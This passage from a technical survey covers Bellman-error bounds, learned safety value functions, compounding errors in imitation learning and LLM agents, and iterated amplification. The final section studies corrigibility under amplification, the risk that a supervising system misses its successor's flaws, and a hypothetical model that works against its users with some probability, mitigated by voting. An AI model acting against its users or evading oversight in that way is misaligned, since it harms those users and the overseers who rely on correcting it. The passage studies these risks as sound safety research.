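If chance affects the next step, the right side is an average over the possible outcomes. The two sides may differ for an estimated V, and researchers call the difference the Bellman error or Bellman residual. The values of the best policy satisfy a similar equation, in which the right side is the highest r + γV(s′) that any action gives. A greedy policy always picks the action with the highest r + γV(s′), using an estimated V.

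### From one-step mismatches to value errors

Suppose the two sides differ by at most β in every state, and let E be the largest difference between V and the policy's true values. In any state s, V(s) is within β of r + γV(s′). Replacing V(s′) with the true value of s′ changes this by at most γE and gives the true value of s. The error in s is therefore at most β + γE. This holds in every state, so E ≤ β + γE, which means

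E ≤ β/(1 − γ).

This is the error recursion from the previous section with γ as the error factor. The proof also works for the best policy's equation, because changing every next value by at most E changes the highest r + γV(s′) by at most γE.

If V satisfies the best policy's equation to within β and the system acts greedily, then V also satisfies the greedy policy's equation to within β, because the greedy action maximizes the right side. V is therefore within β/(1 − γ) of both policies' values, so the greedy policy loses at most 2β/(1 − γ) compared with the best one. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the value error is at most 1 and the loss is at most 2.

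The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose a robot must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever. Room A gives a reward of 0.02 per step and room B gives none, so their true values are 2 and 0. If V assigns both rooms the value 1, the right side of the equation is 0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01 in room A and 0.99 in room B, a mismatch of only 0.01 in each. But the rooms are equally good under V, so the robot may pick B and lose 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

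If we knew only that the values were within 1 of the best policy's values, the guarantee would be far weaker. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove that a value error of α limits the greedy policy's loss to 2γα/(1 − γ), which is 198 here. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* credits Bertsekas with an early result of this kind in 1987.

The size of the mismatch is still a poor guide to the size of the value error. When γ = 0.99 and V is 1 too high in every state, the errors on the two sides nearly cancel and the mismatch is 0.01. If V is instead randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, the mismatch averages 1. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, proved that for the same γ, if the mismatch averages 1 over the states the policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

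### When the inference fails

The bound β/(1 − γ) requires a discount factor γ below 1. Without discounting, a state that gives no reward and leads back to itself has the equation V(s) = V(s). Any number satisfies this equation, so a value of one million passes the check even though the true value is 0. If every run ends within n steps and the final values are correct, the value error is at most nβ, even without discounting.

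The proof also requires a check in every state. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example in which state s₀ leads to state s₁, all rewards are 0, and the data contain only the step from s₀. If V(s₀) is 99 and V(s₁) is 100, the equation holds exactly in s₀, since 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100, but both true values are 0. We could replace 99 with any other number and adjust V(s₁) to match. Adding a step from s₁ to the data would expose the error only if the data also constrained the value of the state after it.

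Many training methods minimize the average mismatch over their data instead of the largest one, but a small average does not guarantee a small value error. Suppose a system has 1,000 states, with a mismatch of 10 in one of them and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.01, which corresponds to a value error of 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1. If the policy starts in the bad state and stays there, the actual value error is 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000.

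The average value error depends on the average mismatch over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted. To relate this to the average over the test states, researchers use a concentrability coefficient C, the highest ratio in any state of the policy's discounted share of visits to the state's share of the test. The average value error is at most C/(1 − γ) times the average mismatch in the test. In the example, the policy spends all its time in a state that makes up a thousandth of the test, so C is 1,000 and the bound gives the correct error of 1,000. If the policy visits a state that the test never samples, C is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error.

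### Experiments on the Bellman error

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, proved a bound of this form for a policy's loss. In their version, C compares the test with the states that the best policy visits, which are usually unknown. They then compared two ways of training a policy, directly maximizing the average value and minimizing the Bellman residual, on 100 random problems with 30 states and four actions each. Both methods used exact calculations, so there was no sampling noise.

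The two methods did equally well when the training states matched those that the best policy visits. Shifting the training distribution towards a single starting state raised C from 1 to 25. Direct maximization was unaffected, but the other method worsened until it barely improved on the initial policy, even though its residual was consistently lower.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested neural networks that predicted the value of a fixed expert policy on five simulated robot tasks. The data came either from the expert or from noisy versions of it. One method directly minimized the Bellman error. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, calculates the right side of the equation from a frozen copy of the network, trains the network to match it, and updates the copy from time to time. The results for the humanoid robot show the pattern:

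| Noise in the data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

The Bellman errors are squared averages, and the value errors are percentages of the average true value. With noisy data, the direct method matched the two sides of the Bellman equation better than before, but its predictions became about ten times worse. The direct method can adjust the values of next states that the data don't otherwise constrain, as in the example with s₀ and s₁. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this within a round because the copy is frozen, and it had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots.

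The simulators were deterministic, so the researchers avoided a problem that random outcomes cause. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1. Its correct value is 0, and the mismatch averages 0. But every observed step shows a difference of 0.99, so a method that minimizes squared observed differences penalizes the correct values. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) describes the squared observed difference as a biased proxy for the squared Bellman error. An unbiased estimate requires two independent samples of what follows the same state and action, and a recorded run usually contains only one.

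Later work has mostly confirmed these limits or minimized a different quantity. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states that data cannot determine the average squared Bellman error without further assumptions. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites an earlier proof that two environments can produce indistinguishable data and still have different Bellman errors, and proposes a related quantity, the Bellman risk, that does not have this flaw. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains language models by comparing the two sides over a whole response instead of at each step, so it does not need a second sample. According to *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), most research on minimizing the residual still concerns evaluating a given policy, and much less is known about using it to find a good one.

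### Values for safety

A sum of rewards is a poor measure of safety, because enough good steps can outweigh a crash. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, instead used the worst moment of a run. Let margin(x) be a number that is negative exactly when state x is a failure, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle. The safety value of x is the lowest margin that the system will ever have if it starts at x and acts as well as possible. It satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

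V(x) = min(margin(x), best next V)

The last term is the highest V that the system can reach with one action. To prove safety, an inequality is enough:

V(x) ≤ min(margin(x), best next V)

Suppose V satisfies this condition and V(x) is at least 0. Then margin(x) is also at least 0, so x is not a failure. Some action also leads to a state where V is at least V(x), and therefore at least 0. The same argument applies there, so by induction the system can stay in states where V ≥ 0 forever. This makes −V a barrier certificate, in the sense used in the section on barriers, for a system that takes the best action. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses links of this kind to apply verification methods from control theory to learned values.

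V can satisfy the condition and still be far from the true safety value. Suppose a robot on a row of tiles can stay put or move to a neighboring tile. The margin is 1 on every tile and −1 off the row, so every tile is safe and has a true value of 1. Let V be 0 on the middle tile and −1 everywhere else. This V satisfies the condition because the robot can stay on the middle tile, and −1 is never higher than a margin or a next value. V is too low on every tile, but the middle tile, where V is 0, is safe to stay on.

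The condition also holds if V is −1 everywhere, which labels no state safe. This V also satisfies the safety equation exactly. Like a reward equation without discounting, the safety equation can have many solutions, but its wrong solutions underestimate safety.

The inequality is sufficient for safety because we need to show only that the system can do at least as well as V predicts. Likewise, with discounted rewards, if V(s) is never higher than the best r + γV(s′), the greedy policy collects at least V(s). To show that this policy is nearly optimal, we also need an upper limit on the value any policy can achieve, which the opposite inequality provides. An optimality claim therefore requires both inequalities to hold at least approximately, so the two sides must be nearly equal.

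### What discounting does to the safety guarantee

The safety equation has an error factor of 1, so repeatedly applying it need not bring an estimate closer to the true values. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discount, which makes the errors shrink and gives the equation a single solution. With it, they learned safe sets for simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give the update rule, which corresponds to this equation:

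V(x) = (1 − γ)·margin(x) + γ·min(margin(x), best next V)

A nonnegative solution no longer guarantees safety. Suppose a car with no brakes or steering is rolling towards a cliff, with a margin of 1 until it falls and −1 afterwards. At k steps from the fall, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive whenever the fall is at least 69 steps away, so the car counts as safe at that distance although it will certainly fall. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is 693 steps.

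The discount acts like a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step, and a run that ends before the crash counts as safe. The discounted solution is therefore never lower than the true safety value. Hsu and colleagues study tasks in which the system must also reach a target. Their discounted equation counts a run that ends before reaching the target as a failure, so its errors are conservative.

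Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues discount the lowest margin differently in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting safe set can still be too large or too small, because late failures count for less. As the discount approaches 1, this error disappears, but the guarantee that the calculation converges is also lost.

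Some discounts preserve the distinction between safe and unsafe states. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin t steps ahead by a positive factor that shrinks with t, which cannot change its sign. In discrete steps, the equation for safety becomes

V(x) = min(margin(x), γ·best next V).

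This equation also has a single solution. That solution gives a valid safe set, as does any V that satisfies the corresponding inequality. For the car without brakes, V is −γᵏ, which is negative at every distance.

The difference in V between safe and unsafe states can become very small. At 1,000 steps from the cliff, V is about −0.00004. If the run has no time limit, the true V of every safe state is exactly 0, because the discounted margins shrink towards 0. A tiny error in a learned V can therefore cause a safe state to be classified as unsafe, or an unsafe state as safe.

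In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) learn from stretches of random length instead of single steps. One parameter ensures convergence and another controls how closely the result approximates the true safety value. They tested the method on simulated and real humanoid robots, where it predicted the limits of safe behavior better than the discounted one-step method.

### Training errors to fall on the safe side

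A learned V will usually violate the inequality in some states. Suppose V never exceeds the margin, but the best next V can be up to δ lower than the current V. After n steps, V may have fallen by nδ, so a state is certain to be safe for n steps only if its V is at least nδ. With δ = 0.001 and 500 steps, V must be at least 0.5. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proves the continuous version, in which the required V is δ times the length of the run. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives a similar limit on the error in both directions, which also grows in proportion to the remaining time.

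Givens and colleagues compared their training method, ConDR, with an existing method called DeepReach. DeepReach trains a neural network on the continuous-time safety equation and penalizes deviations in both directions equally. ConDR puts extra weight on deviations that could make an unsafe state look safe, and it aims to satisfy the inequality with a margin. The researchers tested both methods on a pursuit between two aircraft, modeled with either three or six dimensions.

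| Result | DeepReach, 3D | ConDR, 3D | DeepReach, 6D | ConDR, 6D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states labeled safe | 0.22% | 0.09% | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Safe states labeled unsafe | 0.59% | 0.71% | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Sampled states that violate the conditions | 25% | 1% | 52% | 3% |
| Collisions from safe starting states | 4.6% | 0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

The collision rates are for a pursuer that always steers towards the other aircraft. Against a stronger pursuer in six dimensions, aircraft using ConDR still collided in 7.8 percent of runs, compared with 9.8 percent for DeepReach. ConDR also needs a term in its training loss that discourages the network from labeling too many states unsafe. With only the one-sided penalty, the network labeled every state unsafe.

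V can satisfy the continuous-time equation exactly at almost every state and still be wrong in the dangerous direction, because the equation involves the slope of V, and V may have creases where no slope exists. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that for problems without disturbances, any remaining errors can only make V too high. This problem doesn't arise in discrete steps, where exact equality implies the safe inequality.

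Jang and Xiao trained a network to label as many states safe as possible while penalizing violations of the inequality. They also searched for the worst violations and added them to the training data. In nine obstacle layouts for a simulated car, the network found 97 to 99.9 percent of the safe states, the car never collided, and no state the network labeled safe was found to be unsafe. Each of the six competing methods failed in at least one layout, and one collided in up to 14.6 percent of runs. The new method failed only in three more crowded layouts, where it had to merge obstacles.

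A ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone collided in 0.004 to 0.16 percent of runs with Jang and Xiao's method, and in 0.1 to 13.2 percent with DeepReach. Among dense obstacles, their method recognized only 79 percent of the states they had found to be safe. Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee, because they trained the network to satisfy the inequality but did not prove that it does so in every state.

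## Errors in long runs of learned policies and language models

A low average Bellman error can be misleading when the policy visits states that the test rarely sampled. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, has a similar problem. The data come from the expert's runs, but the learner's own mistakes can take it to states where the expert never goes. For example, if an expert driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, a policy may copy this driving almost perfectly without any examples of steering back from the edge.

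### How one mistake can ruin the rest of a run

Suppose a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in the expert's runs. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits this theorem to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

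Until the first disagreement, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done, so the error rate from the expert's runs applies. By the union bound, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most Tε. After a disagreement, nothing limits the learner's error rate, but the total cost of the run is at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound on extra cost is 10, and a policy can reach it. Suppose the learner takes a wrong first action in 10 percent of runs and otherwise agrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. Its average error over 100 steps is 0.1/100, or 0.001. If the wrong action leads to states where every step costs 1, and the expert's runs cost nothing, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

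Errors grow in a similar way when a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model has an error rate of ε when given the correct previous item, but must use its own previous output instead. For ε = 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items, compared with 0.1 when the previous item is always correct. The same formula applies to von Neumann's memory bit, where a wrong value persists until another error flips it back.

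### Collecting corrections on the learner's own states

Now let ε be the disagreement rate on the learner's own runs. Suppose that a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This recoverability assumption lowers the bound to uTε.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let Jₜ be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so J₀ is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's. The runs behind Jₜ₋₁ and Jₜ differ only in who acts at step t. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at that step, the cost is the same. Otherwise it rises by at most u. The chances of disagreement over all T steps add up to Tε, so J_T exceeds J₀ by at most uTε.

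With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. A u this small is realistic if the expert can quickly correct a mistake, as a driver can after drifting slightly in the lane. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

To achieve a low error rate on the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

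1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
2. Run this policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

After roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, and further rounds can reduce that constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states from all rounds. If no policy of the chosen type can copy the expert in all those states, ε may be far above 0.001. The learner also has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them. Those mistakes were harmless in the racing and Super Mario games that Ross and colleagues used as tests, but they could cause crashes on a real road.

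### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on expert runs alone can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth. Their argument counts runs instead of steps. If the learned policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a share δ of the expert's runs, the extra loss is at most δT, and the amount of data needed to make δ small does not have to depend on T.

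A simplified version of the argument uses a list of one million policies that make no random choices, one of which is the expert's. The learner picks any policy that matches the expert throughout 2,000 recorded runs. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in at least 1 percent of runs would match all 2,000 with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. By the union bound, the chance that any such policy on the list matches all 2,000 runs is at most 0.2 percent. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly has δ below 1 percent, regardless of the number of steps in a run.

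Foster and colleagues extend this to policies that choose actions at random. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's actions a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's relative loss did not grow with the length of the run.

The list of policies has to include the expert's, and the learner should use the same policy at every step. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, T, so longer runs require more data and the quadratic growth returns. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert acts at random.

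Counting disagreements is useless for continuous actions such as steering angles, because an imitator almost never reproduces the expert's exact number. The outcome depends instead on the size of each error and whether later steps shrink it. Suppose that x′ = 1.1x + a, where a is the action, and the expert chooses a = −0.6x, which halves x at every step. If every recorded run starts at x = 0, the data contain only x = 0 and a = 0. An imitator that always outputs 0.01 is off by only 0.01 on these data, but starting from x = 0, it brings x to about 1,378 after 100 steps. Adding the same 0.01 error to the expert's action would keep x below 0.02.

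*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid such exponential growth. With simple imitators, it can occur even when the system and the expert are both stable. With discrete actions, such as a language model's tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. Recorded runs that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent exponential growth, as they would here by showing the expert correcting values of x other than 0.

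### Language models that repeat their own mistakes

If a language model gets each step right with a constant probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, its success rate falls to one half after ln 0.5/ln p steps. That is 69 steps for p = 99 percent and 693 for p = 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish, although the paper's experiments show that p is not constant.

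In one experiment, models were given a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total without first writing out any reasoning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been 99 percent on every turn, 86 percent of its runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point.

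The researchers also measured whether each turn added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell over time, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones. When all of these were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start because the text was longer. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. The conversation is part of the model's state, so an error rate measured in correct conversations has the same weakness as one measured on an expert's runs.

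Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns helped the other models, which is possible in this task because only the latest total matters. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. The researchers manually reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resembled this pattern.

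### Failure rates in longer agent tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for the tasks that the agent completes 50 percent of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time, so doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts 80 percent success on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for 80 percent success was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

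In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. New fits used the curve exp(−(t/s)ᵏ) for the probability of success on a task of length t, where s sets the scale and k = 1 means a constant failure rate. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which Ord took as evidence that the failure rate declines during a task. For the same time horizon, the two values of k give very different predictions:

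| Task length | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% |

But a curve of this shape can arise even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that an agent completes each hour of work without failing with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones. Its average success rate is 50 percent on one-hour tasks and 41 percent on two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 50 percent in the first hour to 18 percent in the second, although it is constant within every task.

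Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible with constant or rising failure rates within tasks, and proposes using repeated runs to tell these apart. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on the same one-hour task with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41 percent, which equals its success rate on two-hour tasks. This match is typical of a constant failure rate. If two successes in a row are more common than success on a task twice as long, the failure rate rises during a task.

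When Zhao applied this test to two METR datasets, none of the main analyses showed a declining rate. Using pairs of runs from different batches, Zhao found evidence of a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older dataset, and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. When Zhao included only the tasks in the newer dataset that people had timed, there was no evidence of a rising rate for any of its ten strongest models.

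The test also assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens.

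Even an exact per-step error rate from a short task may underestimate the error rate for the same steps in a longer task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. In practice, splitting a task this way requires someone to verify the intermediate result.

### A million steps without an error

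In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), leading models reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the twenty-disk version without error by voting on every move.

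A calculation shows why voting can work over such a long run. Suppose each vote is independent and right with probability 0.99, there is only one wrong alternative, and voting continues until one move leads by k votes. The wrong move then wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). With k = 3, a run of a million moves contains about one error on average. With k = 5, the chance of any error in the whole run is about 0.01 percent.

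This depends on the model favoring the right move in every state. If it favored a wrong move in just one state in 10,000, a run would contain about 100 such states, and requiring a larger lead would only make the wrong move more certain to win in them. Majority voting improved accuracy only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' addition task. One possible reason is that all the votes in a turn followed the same conversation, so they were likely to share the errors it caused.

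### Choosing among imperfect next steps

Many tasks have no single correct next move, so a vote may be split among several good ones. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a more general theorem about systems that propose several steps and select one. They call a step useful if a correct solution remains possible after it and it lowers a whole-number measure of the remaining work. In a simplified form, the theorem has three conditions, which must hold in every unfinished but still solvable state that the system can reach:

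- Coverage: each proposal is useful with probability at least α, independently of the others.
- Recognition: when a judge compares a useful step with one that isn't, it prefers the useful one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is above 0.
- Progress: the measure starts at L or less and reaches 0 only at a correct solution.

At each step, the system draws k proposals, has the judge compare every pair r times, and takes the proposal that wins the most pairs. The chance that the whole task fails is at most

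L × ((1 − α)ᵏ + k²·exp(−2rσ²)).

The term (1 − α)ᵏ is the chance that no proposal is useful. The other term bounds the chance that a bad proposal wins a majority against a useful one. If at least one proposal is useful and no bad proposal wins such a majority, every useful proposal beats every bad one, so the overall winner is useful. Each useful step lowers the measure by at least 1, so the task ends after at most L steps, and by the union bound the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step. The comparisons between two proposals must be independent given the proposals, but the steps need not be independent.

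For example, suppose half the proposals are useful and the judge is right 60 percent of the time. With k = 20 and r = 901, a task of 1,000 steps fails with probability at most 0.7 percent. This takes about 171,000 comparisons per step, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues can reduce by having critics reject bad proposals first.

Recognizing a useful step can be hard even when finished solutions are easy to check. Suppose a puzzle counts as solved if a switch is on or if the player has solved a very difficult second puzzle. Anyone can check a finished solution, but we can't know whether turning the switch off is a useful step unless we know whether the second puzzle has a solution.

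Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems whose solutions must pass hidden tests. They generated eight solutions to each problem with GPT-5.4 nano and used the same model to choose among them. The table also shows tests with other models, including a test on math problems. "Perfect selection" is the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was correct.

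| Task and model | One attempt | With selection | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

The system chose among finished solutions, so these results test recognition but not whether the guarantee holds over many steps. They also measure task success rather than safety, and a program can pass the hidden tests and still contain a security hole. The theorem would cover safety only if safe steps were the only ones counted as useful and the judge could recognize them. Generating more proposals would not help the judge do this. If one of 100 possible actions is dangerous and the model proposes all of them equally often, the proposals give no information about which one is dangerous.

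Selection cannot succeed if no proposal is correct, which was the case for 89 percent of the problems that the GPT-5.4 nano system failed to solve. Drawing 16 solutions instead of eight raised the share of problems that selection could solve only from 79.0 to 79.2 percent. Other failures came from the judge. For Gemma-4-31B, always choosing the shortest solution would have solved 62.8 percent of the problems, more than the judge did. For Qwen3.6-27B, selection achieved 24 percent of the possible gain when the judge had access only to the proposed changes, and 40 percent when it also had access to the rest of the code.

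On CommonGen, a writing task in which the model must include certain concepts, using a judge to select between proposals lowered the success rate from 80.5 to 73.0 percent, because the judge's preferences did not match the requirement. If a judge prefers the worse of two proposals more than half the time, repeating the comparison makes the wrong choice more likely.

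## Iterated amplification

A system that calls a model many times and combines the results can outperform the model, but every call makes it slower. Iterated amplification avoids this slowdown by training a new, fast model to imitate the combined system. The new model then replaces the old one inside an even more capable system, and the cycle repeats. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train AI on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge well, such as managing the security of a large computer network.

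### One cycle

In the amplification part of the cycle, a person receives a question that the current model can't answer, splits it into subquestions, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the answers. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives the example of whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. The model can't answer directly, so the person asks it how to measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a liter of water. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. In the other part of the cycle, distillation, a new model learns to give the final answer directly.

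The first model can answer at random. Its answers are then useless, so the first cycle trains a model to copy what the person can do alone. The second cycle trains a model to copy a person who has such models as assistants. With ten subquestions per question, the model after seven cycles imitates a hierarchy with a million people at the bottom, although each cycle needs at most ten calls per question.

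### The intended induction

Let A be the current model, Amp(A) the person working with copies of A, and A′ the model trained to imitate Amp(A). The property P that each cycle should preserve is usually corrigibility, which here means that a system cooperates honestly with people and helps them notice and correct its mistakes. Christiano's argument needs four conditions:

- Start: the first model has P, or the first Amp(A) has P whatever the first model does.
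- Amplification: if A has P, then Amp(A) has P.
- Distillation: if Amp(A) has P and is capable enough to supervise the training of A′, then A′ has P.
- Supervision: Amp(A) is always capable enough.

If these conditions hold for every model the process can produce, then every trained model has P, by induction on the number of cycles.

The induction doesn't show that the models improve, because a chain of models that never improve can meet all four conditions. *Capability amplification* defines an obstruction as a division of the possible models into two groups, where amplifying a model from the first group never produces a system as good as any model in the second. If A′ is never better than Amp(A), a chain that starts in the first group stays there. Membership in the first group is then also an inductive invariant, but it proves that the method won't reach certain abilities.

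In an online discussion with Christiano, a critic pointed out that Amp(A) might supervise well on average and still miss its successor's flaws. To meet the distillation condition, P would therefore also have to include the ability to detect violations of P in the next model.

Christiano replied that Amp(A) can search repeatedly for inputs on which the current A′ misbehaves, while A trains on the subquestions that come up in the search. Even if each search has a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw, A′ need not misbehave on 10 percent of inputs, because five independent searches would all miss the flaw only once in 100,000 times. But if Amp(A) can't recognize a kind of flaw, more searches won't help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explicitly includes this kind of supervision in the method, with the amplified system overseeing the model as it changes.

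### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five kinds of toy problem. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. The system splits the question of where an item is after 20 moves into two smaller questions, first where it is after 10 moves and then where an item in that position goes after 10 more.

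A short program replaced the person, and a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers. The main model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The program handled 6,000 to 24,000 requests per task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

Accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, because an answer at one level depends on several answers from the level below. In the 64-item task, each answer depends on two answers from the model. Suppose splitting and combining are perfect and imitation adds an error rate of 0.1 percent at each level. The error rate is then at most 0.1 percent at the first level, 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 percent at the second, and 3.1 percent at the fifth, which covers 32 to 63 moves.

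The researchers also made sure that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing in the training data. Otherwise, the model would have faced questions unlike those it had trained on. An imitation learner has the same problem when its mistakes take it to states the expert never visited.

These experiments tested accuracy but not corrigibility. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments also provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks into smaller ones.

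DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had already succeeded with a similar cycle. Searching through possible moves made its network play better, and the network then learned to imitate the search. The rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach, described a Go network that plays better the longer it runs, up to a certain level. Training it to imitate its own longer runs would let it reach that level faster but not exceed it.

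Developers of language models use part of this idea when they have a model reason at length and then train it on its conclusions. The previous section's selection experiments on software problems tested amplification without distillation, since the system only chose among finished solutions.

### When errors multiply faster than votes remove them

In 2016, Christiano considered a model that works against its users with probability ε and otherwise behaves well. If ε is 1 percent and a single bad answer can spoil the result, a system that calls the model ten times fails about 10 percent of the time. Each further cycle can multiply the failure rate by ten, so even a rate of one in a billion could reach 100 percent after nine cycles.

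Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, resembles von Neumann's majority gates. Three copies of the system discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. Suppose that each copy fails independently with probability x, and that two good copies always outvote a bad one. The vote then fails only if at least two copies are bad, which has a probability of at most 3x². Since x is at most 10ε after amplification, a full cycle changes the limit on the failure rate from ε to

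3 × (10ε)² = 300ε².

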